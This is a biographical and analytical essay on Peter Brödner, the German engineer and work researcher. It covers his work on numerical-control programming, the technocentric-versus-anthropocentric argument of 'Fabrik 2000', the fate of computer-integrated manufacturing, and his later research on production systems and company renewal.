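# Peter Brödner: engineer and researcher of industrial work

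## Training, machine-tool programming and state research programmes, 1968–1989

Peter Brödner (born 1942) is a German mechanical engineer and researcher of industrial work who studies the relation between skilled workers and the computer-controlled machines they use. His best-known book, "Fabrik 2000" (1985), described two opposed paths for the factory. The University of Siegen's short official biography, *Prof. Dr. Peter Brödner (pens.)*, outlines his career. He studied mechanical engineering in Karlsruhe and Berlin, became an assistant at the Institute for Production Automation of the Technical University (TU) of Berlin in 1968 and took his doctorate there in 1974, though the biography does not give the subject of his thesis. From 1976 to 1989 he managed state-funded industrial research projects. He then became a research director in Gelsenkirchen, retired in 2005 and taught at the University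 of Siegen, which made him an honorary professor.

Brödner's degree is in engineering, and the label "sociologist" describes the work he later did. The industrial sociologist Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen, in *Laudatio für Peter Brödner anlässlich der Verleihung der Honorarprofessur* (2014), counted 274 publications up to that year, in journals ranging from information technology to social science, and remarked that Brödner had always worked between disciplines. As early as 1981, while still managing engineering projects, he published a social history of data processing with two co-authors.

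### Taylorism and numerical control

Taylorism, named after the American engineer Frederick W. Taylor, is a way of organising work in which office specialists decide how to do a job and prescribe each step for workers to carry out. In *Introduction*, a handbook chapter on shaping work and technology, Brödner and Oehlke (2008) trace the idea to a belief that people can describe the world completely in objective terms, so that managers can model work, control it and eventually do without it. They grant that the approach succeeded while markets for simple mass products were growing. Once customers wanted more variety, narrow jobs became a handicap because they kept workers from developing the skills needed to change products quickly. Absenteeism and staff turnover also rose, and firms had trouble recruiting.

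Shops that made metal parts singly or in small batches had largely escaped this treatment. Conventional automatic lathes took so long to reset that they were economical only for large series, as Hirsch-Kreinsen explains in *Nationale Entwicklungspfade der Fertigungstechnik* (2004), a history of machine-tool control in the United States and Germany. Numerical control (NC) removed that barrier. The operator of an NC machine loads a coded program of dimensions instead of turning handwheels, and the control unit converts the numbers into movements of the tool. The American manufacturer John T. Parsons conceived the method in the 1940s while looking for a cheaper way to make templates for helicopter rotor blades, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed a milling machine that ran from punched tape in 1952. From the early 1970s makers began to build a computer into the control unit.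 Computerised numerical control (CNC), as this was called, added a memory in which a worker could store and alter a program at the machine.

Sociologists at first expected numerical control (NC) to extend Taylorism to the last skilled work in the metal industry, with a programmer in the office and a semi-skilled worker tending the machine. Brödner came to a similar view. In his account, manufacturers had first divided craft work into specialised activities, Taylor had then separated conception from execution, and NC extended that separation by making programming a special task of the planning office.

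American and West German engineers developed different kinds of numerical control (NC). The US Air Force funded the American development, which was aimed at machining the curved surfaces of aircraft parts and needed elaborate controls and lengthy programming away from the machine. Until the 1970s, workers using American controls generally could not change the program in the workshop, and after that they could change very little. In West Germany, machine-tool builders led the development. They sold to many small and medium-sized firms with varied orders and trained craftsmen, and fairly soon offered controls on which a worker could enter or correct data. The historian David F. Noble had attributed the American path to managers' wish to control labour. Hirsch-Kreinsen, who drew on more than 30 interviews with the first generation of NC experts, gives more weight to the structure of industry,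 the training of workers and the way each state funded research. He dates a strong push for manual programming at the control to the mid-1970s, a decade before the project for which Brödner is credited.

### Research at TU Berlin

Brödner's early work was on forecasting. The federal labour office commissioned his institute to predict how far automation would go in one-off and small-batch production and how it would affect jobs. In *Automatisierung und Arbeitsplatzstrukturen*, Brödner and Hamke (1970) reported the second stage of the study, which used data from ten German mechanical engineering firms. Their mathematical model was meant to combine the running economics of the machines, the capital outlay, the difficulties of changing over, the learning that eases those difficulties, and general trends in production technology. They fitted the model to the observed spread of NC machines and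 projected it forward. Since each level of automation came with a typical set of jobs, a forecast of machines could also serve as a forecast of the skills firms would need.

The part on costs bears directly on what he did later. A comparison of machines alone, the two engineers argued, usually gives a false picture, because it leaves out programming. Together with the extra capital cost, programming is the main expense to set against the time that an NC machine saves on each piece. They therefore compared the cost of a finished piece, with the programming time spread over the whole number produced. In simplified form:

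cost per piece = (machining time × machine rate) + (programming time × programming rate) ÷ number of pieces

As an invented example, a program that takes four hours to write adds about 14 seconds per part if it is used for 1,000 parts, but 24 minutes per part if it is used for only ten. NC is therefore economical for small batches only if programming is cheap, so who writes the program, and how, affects costs as well as the quality of work.

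Brödner and Hamke also warned that the usual investment calculations of the time could lead a firm to reject an NC machine without good reason, because they covered only the machine and left out the organisational changes that came with it.

### The state programmes and the agencies in Bonn and Karlsruhe

In 1976 Brödner moved from doing research to managing it, first in the Humanization of Working Life programme (*Humanisierung des Arbeitslebens*, HdA), which the West German government had begun in 1974. The programme paid for projects in which firms and researchers tried out better working conditions and other ways of organising work. Some projects dealt with strain and hazards, while others gave workers larger tasks or let a group run its own part of production.

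The German HdA programme drew on older, partly foreign ideas. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London had found in British coal mines that self-regulating groups produced more than groups under a strict division of labour, and Norway and Sweden had built national programmes on such findings. Brödner and Oehlke call the German effort mainly experimental. It never matched the scale of Swedish efforts, where the Work Life Fund put about 30 billion kronor into 25,000 projects between 1990 and 1995. The HdA did influence how people tell the history of German factories. *Erwerbsorientierungen und Teamarbeit* (Kleinwechter 2014), a study of teamwork at Volkswagen, begins its history of group work with the programme.

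A German ministry usually hands such projects to a project management agency (*Projektträger*), often a department of a large research centre. The agency turns the ministry's aims into a call for proposals, and firms and institutes respond with outlines. Its staff decide with the help of outside experts which outlines deserve money, and they may press separate applicants to work together. They check each project's progress and spending while it runs. At the end they assess the results and make sure other firms can read about them. An official in this position can influence which problems get money, who takes part and what counts as success.

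Brödner worked at the HdA's agency in Bonn before moving to the production engineering agency (PFT) of the Karlsruhe research centre. Neither the university's biography nor Hirsch-Kreinsen's speech gives a date for the move. Hirsch-Kreinsen recalls meeting him in Karlsruhe in 1981, at a conference on new technologies and the quality of jobs, so he may have moved by then. Over the whole period, his projects covered NC programming, flexible manufacturing systems, production planning and control, and what he called anthropocentric production systems, meaning machines and software built as tools for skilled workers.

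The move took him from a programme about work to an agency for production technology, at a time when production engineers had ambitious plans for computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM). CIM was to link design, planning and production through shared data, so that data from a computer drawing would pass into machine programs without anyone retyping it. In some versions, the factory would have few workers or none. According to *NC-Prozeßkette in Kleinbetrieben* (Engstler 2002), an engineering thesis on NC programming in small firms, the term dates from 1973 and became a slogan in the mid-1980s. Günter Spur, a leading production engineer, promised in 1984 that CIM would raise productivity, speed and flexibility to levels that conventional factories could not reach. Practice lagged far behind. In 1986, according to a count Engstler cites, fewer than 500 West German installations connected design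 software with NC programming.

The Karlsruhe agency's work covered social research as well as hardware. Number 137 in its report series, ISF München's *Arbeitsorganisation bei rechnerintegrierter Produktion* (1988), was about how metalworking firms organised work as they brought in the new systems. The report on workshop-oriented programming, published in 1989, was number 138.

### Workshop-oriented programming

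In workshop-oriented programming (WOP), skilled workers write and test machine programs on the shop floor instead of receiving them from a planning office. Suppose, for example, that a lathe has to turn a shaft from a steel bar 40 mm in diameter. The first 50 mm from the end face should be 30 mm in diameter, followed by a cone that widens at 15 degrees to the axis until it reaches the full 40 mm.

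In the older arrangement a planner starts from the drawing and does some trigonometry. The radius has to grow by 5 mm, so the cone is 5 ÷ tan 15° = 18.66 mm long and ends 68.66 mm from the face. If the tool can take off 2.5 mm of depth at a time, the job needs two passes, and the first has to stop where the cone reaches a diameter of 35 mm, which is 59.33 mm from the face. The planner then writes something like this:

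```
N10 T1 S800 M3
N20 G0 X35 Z2
N30 G1 Z-59.33 F0.2
N40 X40 Z-68.66
N50 G0 X42
N60 Z2
N70 X30
N80 G1 Z-50
N90 X40 Z-68.66
```

Each line is one step. T picks the tool, S sets the spindle speed, M3 starts the spindle and F sets the feed. G0 moves the tool quickly through the air, and G1 makes a straight cut. X is the diameter and Z is the distance along the axis, measured from the end face. A real program would also need coolant commands and a correction for the rounded tip of the tool. The planner punches the lines onto tape, and the worker clamps the bar, loads the tape and presses start.

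Suppose the bar chatters, and the worker can hear that a 1 mm depth of cut would be safer. The work then takes five passes instead of two, and each of the first four needs a newly calculated end point. Nobody can edit a punched tape at the machine, so the job goes back to the office.

By the early 1970s, German universities had developed EXAPT, a programming language that let office computers do much of the arithmetic. CNC controls later gained ready-made cycles for common cuts. Workers still had to think in code, but according to Engstler, these aids made programming at the machine easy enough for simpler parts, while harder parts were still programmed in the office.

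With WOP, the worker describes the part and the computer works out the tool path. At the control or a separate computer nearby, he selects shapes from pictures and enters their measurements, such as a 40 mm bar, a 30 mm cylinder 50 mm long, and a cone at 15 degrees. He enters the tool, depth of cut, feed and speed separately. The system calculates the end points and divides the cut into passes. An animation then shows the tool removing metal, so the worker can spot a wrong measurement before it spoils any steel. If the bar chatters during machining, he changes the depth of cut and the system recalculates the passes.

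The operator programs the next part while the machine cuts a shaft. According to Engstler, WOP at the control makes sense only with this overlap, because otherwise an expensive machine stands idle during programming. The shop also has to match programming time to the length of the running job, since a ten-minute batch leaves little time to program a difficult part.

The case for the method rests on Brödner's view that much of what a good machinist knows, such as the sound of a cut or the behaviour of a particular steel, is tacit, and that nobody can turn all of it into rules for a program. Brödner and Oehlke count workers' practical experience and commitment among the main sources of productivity, and conclude that software should support workers, not replace them. Engstler, who writes as an engineer with no stake in that debate, agrees on the practical side that WOP uses the craftsman's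 knowledge of cutting, spares him the calculations and tends to motivate him. It still needs well-trained people at the machines.

WOP's limits are technical. Milling with five axes in motion at once is too complex for it. Lathes with powered tools sometimes are too, and the worker may have to add code by hand. Many systems ran only on particular controls, so a shop with machines from several makers had to deal with several ways of programming.

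### What the project changed

The project ran in the second half of the 1980s as joint development work with the German machine-tool industry, and Brödner supervised it for the Karlsruhe agency. Hirsch-Kreinsen called it unquestionably one of the most successful projects Brödner supervised there, and a lasting milestone for controls that suit operators and skilled workers, which influenced control design for years. Hirsch-Kreinsen knows the subject well, but his verdict needs support from other sources, because he was a friend giving a speech in Brödner's praise and said in it that the project had inspired his own post-doctoral thesis.

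In 1986 and 1987 the Munich institute ISF, where Hirsch-Kreinsen later did his historical study of NC, surveyed 1,096 West German firms in the capital-goods industries. According to the results, which Engstler reproduces, 61.9% of the mechanical engineering firms used CNC machines, and 71.2% of those users did at least some programming in the workshop. In 38.4% the workshop did most of it. Workshop programming was therefore already common two years before the WOP report appeared, so the project cannot have created the practice. Engstler attributes the trend to more convenient controls and to the late arrival of small firms, which took up NC without ever having built a programming office.

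In the same survey, machine operators did most of the programming in only 13.1% of the mechanical engineering firms with CNC. Setters and foremen presumably did much of the "workshop" programming. There was still plenty of room for a graphical method that an ordinary machinist could learn quickly.

Ross (1985), in *Die CNC-Technik in Aus- und Weiterbildung*, a survey of training courses, quoted a forecast that a third of future programming would be done at the machine, a third at a nearby station with a small computer, and a third on large central computers. Ross expected the small computers to take more than a third. He also expected hand entry at the machine to lose importance in the long run, at least in highly automated plants, because design data would flow straight into production. He was not hostile to workshop programming, which operators had told him made their work more interesting.

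Sixteen years later, when Engstler finished his thesis, the outcome was mixed. WOP had become more important in the preceding years, and he expected this to continue, helped by controls built on ordinary personal computers. The flow of design data that was supposed to make WOP unnecessary had been slow to arrive. In a 1998 German survey, only 31.5% of firms used their design data for NC programming and manufacture. But most of the programming systems on sale were independent packages for separate computers, much as Ross had foreseen, and complex parts more or less required them.

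There is less evidence about money. Brödner and Oehlke write that projects on work-oriented NC programming, among others, improved economic performance as well as the quality of work, but they cite an earlier paper by Brödner for this and give no figures. Hirsch-Kreinsen's speech also gives no figures for the project's cost or for the controls that firms sold because of it. The survey and the longer history of German controls suggest a more modest claim than his. Workshop programming was already common, and the project probably helped to give it a graphical form that makers of controls could build and sell.

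The name WOP remained in use after the funding ended. *Werkstattorientierte Produktionsunterstützung am WOP-Zentrum Berlin* (1992) describes a centre in Berlin where users and vendors of WOP systems met, and where WOP had come to mean support for shop-floor production in general, not just programming. By then Brödner had been in Gelsenkirchen for three years.

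## Two paths for the factory: the argument of "Fabrik 2000"

In 1981 Brödner, D. Krüger and B. Senf published "Der programmierte Kopf" ("The Programmed Head"), a social history of data processing. Hirsch-Kreinsen recalls it as one of the works that introduced him to the sociology of computer work. A social history looks for the computer's origins in how people organised work, and Brödner kept to that approach when he wrote about the factory.

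"Fabrik 2000" came out in Berlin in 1985. Brödner opened it by remarking that visions of the future factory had seldom been so numerous or so bold, and that they had begun to look like professions of faith. The five chapters of the English edition, *The Shape of Future Technology* (1990), cover the prophecies, the origins of the factory, the "technocentric route" (equated with "fossilized Taylorism" in the chapter title), the "anthropocentric route", and the case for and against the alternative. Brödner restated much of this argument in a talk at Siegen, *Industrie 4.0 und Big Data* (2014), and in an article of the same title (2015), when he knew how computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) had turned out.

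### From divided work to linked computers

In the 2015 article Brödner traces the computer to the same division of labour that he saw behind numerical control (NC). He argues that competing firms divided work ever more finely to raise output and hire cheaper labour, so planning the pieces and fitting them together took more and more effort. Planners work with signs, such as drawings, lists and schedules, and their work could in turn be broken into fixed procedures and handed to a machine. Charles Babbage designed a programmable calculating machine for such procedures in the 19th century but failed to build it with mechanical parts. Konrad Zuse built one with electrical parts a hundred years later.

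One-off and small-batch production fits badly into this development because the firm can spread the cost of planning each new order over only a few pieces. NC made such work easier to automate. But according to *Vernetzte Produktion*, Thorade's (2020) history of CIM in West Germany, firms that replaced their old machines also had to adapt other parts of production and retrain people in design as well as manufacture. They paid for this long before they saw any savings.

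By the early 1980s many firms had computers in several departments. Designers drew on screens, machines ran from programs, and planning offices scheduled orders with software, but each system kept its own data. Throughput time, the time an order takes to pass through the factory, had not fallen as hoped. Brödner listed the decade's problems as long throughput times, high stocks and weak productivity. Advocates of CIM would have agreed with most of this list, but they disagreed with him about the remedy.

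### The case for CIM

The engineers' remedy was CIM, which would link the separate systems. Several large companies presented it at the Hannover trade fair in 1985. Günter Spur, who directed the Production Technology Centre in Berlin, called 1986 a turning point for manufacturing firms.

There were good reasons for this enthusiasm, and Spur's promises for CIM rested on them. New products took years to develop and then sold for only a few years, while customers increasingly wanted their own versions. A firm in a high-wage country could hardly afford to pay people to copy the same dimensions from one system into the next, making new mistakes at each step. If it entered the data once and used them everywhere, it might make small series, and eventually single pieces, at about the cost of mass production.

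August-Wilhelm Scheer, a professor of business informatics in Saarbrücken, added an argument that Brödner could not easily dismiss as Taylorism. Scheer reasoned that firms had divided work largely because one person could take in only so much information. Databases and programs that respond to the user's questions extend that capacity, so a firm can recombine separate tasks at one workplace. Scheer's well-known diagram of CIM is shaped like a Y, with business planning on one arm and engineering on the other, joined by common data. A single stored design would supply the parts list, the work plan and the cost estimate. Scheer also insisted that managers had to reorganise the firm, and wanted them to take employees' knowledge and worries into account.

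Scheer therefore differed less from Brödner than the labels suggest. Both men wanted fewer, larger tasks. But Scheer wanted the firm to fit its structure to the flow of information early on, so that it would not have to reorganise again for later software. Brödner wanted to start with the working group and its tasks and choose the software afterwards. Scheer saw limited human capacity as the bottleneck, while Brödner thought that skilled people's ability to judge a situation was the resource most in danger of being wasted.

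Other versions of CIM fit his criticism better. The 1977 prospectus for the US Air Force programme from which the idea grew described "too much human involvement" in production as a problem. Thorade observes that most of the German models hardly mention people and treat their work as a gap that the computer has yet to fill. Programs called expert systems were meant to fill some of these gaps by applying rules collected from specialists to decisions that would otherwise need a specialist.

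### The two paths compared

The table sets out the two design strategies on the points where they differ.

| | Technocentric path | Anthropocentric path |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | A central office plans, gives instructions and checks results, more and more through software | A group plans its own orders within goals and dates agreed with management |
| Where knowledge sits | In programs, databases and expert systems | In skilled workers, who go on learning in the job |
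| What the software is for | To take over human work | To serve as a tool for human work |
| How the firm divides work | By operation, with one department for turning, another for milling and so on | By product, with one group making a family of parts from start to finish |
| How the factory copes with disturbances | The office replans, and operators step in when the automation fails | The group changes the method or the sequence on the spot |

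Both paths use networks and shared data, and Brödner did not object to integration itself. At the METAV trade fair in 1988, his agency in Karlsruhe showed a linked production system in which machines and computers exchanged data over Ethernet and the software was designed for skilled workers.

The 2015 article's discussion of disturbances draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in the early 1980s. Designers automate to replace human skill, yet the factory depends on that skill whenever the system fails. People lose skills they do not use, so the more reliably the automation runs, the less prepared its operators are for a failure.

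In an invented example, a customer orders 20 special shafts, each of which needs five operations. In the technocentric factory, a designer draws the shaft on a screen, software turns the drawing into machine programs, and the planning system assigns each operation a machine and a date. The batch then travels from department to department. If the steel is harder than specified and the tools wear out too fast, the operator reports a fault and a programmer changes the cutting speed. By then the batch has missed its slot in the next department, and the planning system has to reschedule that order and several others.

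In the anthropocentric factory, the order goes to a production island, a group of workers with all the machines it needs for such parts. The group receives the same drawing data and a delivery date. One worker programs the first machine with workshop-oriented programming (WOP) while colleagues set up the rest. When the steel turns out to be too hard, the machinist lowers the speed and the group brings another job forward.

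Suppose each operation needs 40 minutes of setup plus 10 minutes per shaft, and every batch queues for three days before a department can start on it.

- **Separate departments:** one operation on the batch takes 40 + 20 × 10 = 240 minutes, or four hours. Five operations take 20 hours, which is two and a half working days. Five queues add 15 days, so the order needs 17.5 days.
- **Production island:** the order queues once, for three days. The group sets up all five machines together in 40 minutes and passes each shaft on as soon as it is ready. The first shaft takes 50 minutes and the other 19 follow at intervals of 10 minutes, which makes 280 minutes in all. The customer's shafts are ready on the fourth day.

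About 12 of the 14 days saved come from removing four of the queues, and the rest from working in parallel. None of this requires a new computer, which supports Brödner's argument that the engineers were trying to solve an organisational problem with technology. But the example favours him. It assumes that the island has five machines free at the same moment, and machines reserved for one family of parts may stand idle when there are too few orders for those parts. A supporter of CIM could add that good scheduling software also shortens queues. If it cut each one to half a day, the order would pass through the separate departments in five days. That would have to be tested in a real factory, where deliveries arrive late and tools break.

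### The economic claim and the moral claim

Brödner argued for the anthropocentric factory on the grounds that it is more flexible and productive, and that work should develop the people who do it. Others had combined these arguments before him. In his 2014 talk, he described the core idea of the Humanization of Working Life programme (HdA), founded under the research minister Hans Matthöfer, as raising productivity by improving working conditions.

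The economic claim largely doesn't depend on workers developing their skills. The arithmetic of the 20 shafts is the same whether or not anyone on the island learns anything, and a firm could set up such groups purely to shorten delivery times, then work them hard. Skill matters to the calculation because of disturbances. If materials, orders and machines often behave unexpectedly, a firm has a commercial reason to train its workers and let them make decisions. That reason weakens as products become more uniform or software gets better at handling the unexpected, and it never covers abilities the firm can't use. Someone who believes that work should develop people would want the training anyway, and would have to defend it when it did not pay.

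The two claims can also conflict over jobs. A study of works councils from around 1990, which Thorade quotes, includes a plant where capacity rose by 40% after a modernisation that eliminated jobs. The works council had agreed to the cuts because it believed they made the remaining jobs more secure. A successful island might have the same effect. Brödner asks in the title of his last chapter whether a "farewell to necessary work" is coming. The chapter has a section on "the dangers of segmentation", presumably the danger that a skilled core does well while others lose their place. Trade unionists in IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, had a related suspicion about the HdA and warned that some firms were presenting ordinary rationalisation as humanisation to get federal money.

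### What German firms achieved with CIM

The government funded CIM equipment and training and set up 16 advice centres for small and medium-sized firms, adding five more in eastern Germany after reunification. Smaller firms still hesitated to adopt it. Hans-Jörg Bullinger, a Fraunhofer institute director and early advocate of CIM, conceded in 1988 that most companies lacked the money, organisation and staff for a CIM-ready factory.

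By the mid-1990s the wider failure was plain. Thorade reports that fully linked systems broke down too often, that some never got past the test stage, and that others ran only with specialists constantly present. Some were not flexible at all. A few projects took so long that the equipment was out of date when it started work. Germans came to speak of "CIM ruins". Most firms ended up with partial links between systems, which agrees with the modest survey figures Engstler collected on the use of design data in NC programming. Thorade worked from handbooks, studies and conference volumes rather than company cases, so she describes the pattern but not how many projects failed or what they cost.

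This record supports the critical half of Brödner's argument well. In 1985, when the slogan was near its height, he doubted that linked computers would produce a workerless factory, and they did not. Bullinger himself said in 1991 that the results had weaknesses similar to those of Taylorist organisation, with local successes and little attention to the whole. Brödner noted in 2015 that firms had built many networked systems, but that skilled people mostly ended up starting and steering functions that were supposed to run by themselves.

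Other explanations also fit the facts. Interfaces between different makers' systems were immature, and many firms lacked trained staff. Scheer had complained as early as 1987 that companies would not reorganise. IBM and Siemens sold CIM largely as a way to connect equipment customers already owned, while the theory called for redesigning the whole factory. It is therefore fair to say in Scheer's defence that hardly anyone tried CIM as he conceived it, though a plan that so few firms can carry out has a serious fault.

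The failure of CIM is weaker evidence for the constructive half of the argument. It shows that one path was hard, but the other might have been just as hard. Brödner concedes in the 2015 article that many attempts to build self-steering units also failed, because they disrupted habits of thought, routines and power relations. Resistance to reorganisation could explain much of the trouble on both paths. His claim that the cellular structures proved highly productive and innovative needs support from comparisons between companies, which he and others made only in the following decades.

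Thorade leaves open whether critics like Brödner turned German industry away from the automatic factory. Breakdowns and costs had already discredited many projects, and Japanese production methods had impressed managers since the 1970s. Engineers who had promoted CIM did change direction. Hans-Jürgen Warnecke, another Fraunhofer director, proposed a decentralised "fractal factory" in the early 1990s. From 1994 to 1997, Spur took part in an academy project on future production systems that brought engineers together with social scientists, economists and historians.

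### Kern and Schumann, Piore and Sabel

Two other books, both published in 1984, announced the end of the old factory. In "Das Ende der Arbeitsteilung?", the sociologists Horst Kern and Michael Schumann studied German industry and concluded that managers in its core sectors were beginning to treat the intelligence of production workers as an asset. They called this change the "new production concepts". Critics replied that the upgrading of work could so far be seen only in plans for new technology, not on the shop floor. In "The Second Industrial Divide", Michael Piore and Charles Sabel took a longer and more international view. They presented mass production as one historical choice among several, and saw a chance for craft-based firms that could change their products quickly.

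Kern and Schumann offered observations from German plants, and Piore and Sabel offered a theory of how markets and industries change. Brödner's contribution was technical. Hirsch-Kreinsen, who ranks the three books together for German readers, says that "Fabrik 2000" stood out because Brödner knew the machines and described alternative ways of developing them, while others wrote more generally about the flexibility of microelectronics. An engineer could take a design brief from the book, but it offered less evidence than Kern and Schumann's fieldwork that firms were moving in the direction it proposed.

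Hirsch-Kreinsen also calls the book a bestseller and Brödner's most influential, but gives no sales figures. Its vocabulary lasted, and Thorade organises her account of CIM around the opposition between technocentric and human-centred models. But she adds that most of the systems firms installed followed the technocentric model.

### Mike Cooley and the European discussion

The translation, made from the second German edition of 1986, appeared in a Springer series on human-centred systems with an introductory text by Mike Cooley. Cooley, an Irish engineer who worked in Britain, helped initiate the Lucas Aerospace plan of the 1970s, in which employees of the arms manufacturer proposed socially useful products that the company could make instead. *Industrie und Glück*, an Austrian review of a 1981 book on the plan, credits Cooley with describing the faults of the economic system at length but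 criticizes the lack of discussion of alternatives.

In *Human Centred Systems*, a paper for system designers, Cooley had argued that deskilling was spreading from the shop floor to intellectual work, including design. In his introduction to Brödner's book, he complained more broadly about the gap between what technology could do and what it does. Engineers can guide a missile to another continent, he wrote, while blind people find their way around cities much as they did in the Middle Ages. The introduction placed a book about lathes and planning offices within a political argument about what technology is for, and gave the moral claim more prominence than the economic one.

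Trade unions, including IG Metall, had meanwhile prompted a practical test. From 1986 to 1989, the European Community's information technology programme, ESPRIT, funded a project called "Human Centred CIM". A Danish team improved design software to suit its users, an English team built a machine control for skilled workers, and a German team developed two prototype planning tools for production islands. Some unionists objected that the computer was still at the centre and that the factory workers concerned were given a say too late or not at all. Thorade's account of the project does not mention Brödner.

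Brödner did contribute to the European Commission's technology forecasting programme, FAST, editing a 1987 volume on "computer and human integrated manufacturing". In 1990, FAST commissioned a large study of anthropocentric production systems. According to Cheshire Henbury, the consultancy that wrote its research recommendations, one purpose was to persuade ESPRIT to adopt the human-centred approach as Europe's own. Commission texts now gave the idea an openly commercial purpose. In *Anthropocentric Production Systems are Socio-Technological Innovations*, Wobbe argued for the Commission that customised, high-quality goods required such systems, and CORDIS, the Commission's project database, calls them the key to modernising European manufacturing. Both are statements of policy, not tests of the claims. Brödner made a similar case at a 1993 conference in *Anthropocentric Production Systems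 — A European Response to the Challenges of Global Markets*. Franz Lehner wrote the Commission's synthesis report on the subject, *Anthropocentric production systems*, which is listed among the publications of the Gelsenkirchen institute that Brödner had joined in 1989.

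## Research on production systems in Gelsenkirchen, 1989–2005

The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia founded the Institut Arbeit und Technik (Institute for Work and Technology) in Gelsenkirchen, in the Ruhr coal and steel district, in 1988. According to a retrospective published by the institute, earlier attempts to set up a permanent research institute to preserve the lessons of the Humanization of Working Life programme (HdA) had failed, and the government of Johannes Rau took up the idea. Trade unions and some employers had complained that German researchers did too little to help firms make work both humane and competitive. The founders wanted researchers to develop solutions with firms and then test them.

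Brödner arrived in Gelsenkirchen in 1989 to lead the production systems department, one of the institute's four departments. He had supervised other people's projects in Karlsruhe but now ran his own research, and its subject shifted from the machine to the company that used it. Hilbert and Rehfeld recall in *30 Jahre Forschung für den Strukturwandel* that anthropocentric production, the worker-centred path described in "Fabrik 2000", was a guiding idea for the whole institute from the early 1990s.

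His closest colleagues included Hansjürgen Paul, who worked on data models and software, and Erich Latniak, with whom he published findings on organisational change in German industry in 2004. He and the work researcher Ulrich Pekruhl wrote about group work as a competitive advantage in *Menschenzentrierte Erneuerung der Produktion und Gruppenarbeit als Wettbewerbsfaktor* (Brödner and Pekruhl, 1994). He wrote a guide for managers, *Frischer Wind in der Fabrik* (Brödner and Kötter, 1999), with Wolfgang Kötter, an engineer and psychologist at the Berlin firm GITTA. The human-factors engineer Waldemar Karwowski and Gavriel Salvendy edited the 1994 handbook in which Brödner set out his design principles at length.

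### The comparison with Japan

By 1990 Japanese manufacturers had alarmed German machine-tool builders. In *Erfolgsfaktoren des japanischen Werkzeugmaschinenbaus*, Brödner and Schultetus (1992) examined why the Japanese machine-tool industry was successful. They did the study for the union IG Metall, the machine-tool makers' association and a German productivity organisation. Brödner reprinted key figures in his chapter of *Aspects of Integrated Company Renewal* (1997), a collection from his institute. The company figures are for 1990, and the German average is for all mechanical engineering in 1989.

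| | Production value per employee (DM) | Value added per employee (DM) | Personnel costs as share of production value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm A | 650,000 | 336,000 | 10% |
| Japanese firm B | 795,000 | 517,000 | 12% |
| Japanese firm C | 725,000 | 249,000 | 10% |
| German average | 179,000 | 95,000 | 34% |
| German firm A | 239,000 | 119,000 | 31% |
| German firm B | 283,000 | 132,000 | 23% |
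| German firm C | 311,000 | 149,000 | 24% |
| German firm D | 199,000 | 113,000 | 38% |

Production value includes everything a firm buys in. A company that assembles purchased castings, motors and controls will show a high production value per employee even if its own people do little. Value added subtracts the purchases, so it is the fairer measure of what the workforce and its equipment achieve. The difference matters most for Japanese firm C, whose production value per employee is four times the German average, while its value added per employee is 2.6 times the average.

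The gap is very large even on the fairer measure, and Brödner concluded that leading producers in mechanical engineering were about three times as productive as average ones. He attributed this to how they organised and managed work. But seven anonymous firms are a small basis for that conclusion, and a study of "success factors" that begins with successful firms may miss others that organised work in the same way and did badly.

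Longer hours explain part of the gap. Brödner put Japanese working time at about 30% above the German level. Dividing the Japanese figures by 1.3 reduces firm C's to about 192,000 DM, which is still twice the German average and well above the best German firm.

The exchange rate, which the chapter does not give, could also distort the comparison, but it does not affect the ratio of personnel costs to value added. That ratio comes to 18% to 29% for the Japanese firms and 49% to 67% for the four German ones. Lower pay at the Japanese firms might account for some of the difference.

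Differences in equipment and products are harder to dismiss. In the same table, plant and equipment comes to roughly 95,000 to 225,000 DM per employee at the Japanese firms, against 31,000 to 105,000 DM at the four German firms. More machinery per employee raises value added per employee under almost any form of organisation. A firm that makes standard lathes in long runs can also reach high value added per employee more easily than one that builds special machines to order, and the table does not separate the two.

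Brödner replied that hours and culture explain only small fractions of the differences. He accepted that work is rooted in a country's industrial culture and that this makes methods hard to transfer. His main evidence was that almost every industry and developed country had a few firms far ahead of their competitors, so their lead could not be a national trait. For cars, he could point to "The Machine That Changed the World", the 1990 study by Womack, Jones and Roos, in which the leading producers were twice as productive in assembly as conventional ones.

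His own table supports this reply only weakly. The four German firms exceed the German average in value added per employee by between 19% and 57%, far less than threefold, and one of them made a loss. Brödner also reports that over 90% of employees in large Japanese manufacturing companies worked in groups, but that until shortly before he wrote, these groups mostly rotated jobs in an otherwise conventional workplace. If the three Japanese machine-tool makers were typical, the self-managing groups he recommended can't explain much of their lead.

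### How a company should renew itself

Brödner's model of renewal has six parts, and he thought firms would get big improvements only by combining them. An invented company that builds pumps to order in 300 versions can show how the parts fit together.

The company first redesigns the product. Designers work early on with purchasing and production staff to replace the 300 designs with a small set of standard housings, shafts and motors, which they can combine to suit each customer. The factory then has far fewer different parts to make and store, and customers keep their choice.

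On the shop floor, production islands like those in "Fabrik 2000" divide up the orders instead of the work. By 1997 Brödner had extended this principle to the offices, with islands for order management and design as well as production and assembly. One office team handles a whole order, so a drawing no longer waits at one desk after another.

Management then plans results and leaves the activities to the groups. For example, it might tell a production island to deliver 40 pumps of a certain quality by Friday, and its group decides who does what and in which order. Brödner expected workers to keep and extend their skills this way, because they would have to solve whole problems.

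Computers come in only after the new groups are formed, as tools for them. The islands share a database and have to agree on its definitions. If "finished" means machined to one group and tested to another, the delivery dates will be wrong. Brödner therefore wanted the people who would use the data to help design the data model, and he called the result the organisation's external memory.

The company also has to treat training as an investment, on a par with buying machinery. The training should cover how to settle disagreements and redesign work, as well as technical skills. But Oliver Strohm and Julia Kuark of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, writing in the same 1997 collection, found that companies introducing production planning systems had spent an average of 71% of the project budget on hardware and software and 4% on training.

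The sixth part is participation, which Brödner also saw as the way to achieve the other five. He distinguished between consulting employees, where they make suggestions and managers decide, and delegating decisions to them. Quality circles, in which workers meet to discuss improvements, are a form of consultation. He thought they usually started well and then faded, as people saw that their ideas had no effect in an unchanged organisation. He expected self-managing groups to last because they change everyday work.

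Brödner favored delegation for practical reasons. Knowledge of a complicated product is scattered across the factory, and people share it more willingly when managers take their interests seriously. Recognition from colleagues can motivate people as strongly as pay. A group that coordinates itself also needs fewer supervisors. In return, managers have to regularly inform employees about the firm's markets and finances, agree on goals with each group, and adjust the pay system to reward skill and punctual delivery. Brödner called participation necessary but not sufficient, because a process that depends on trust can break down.

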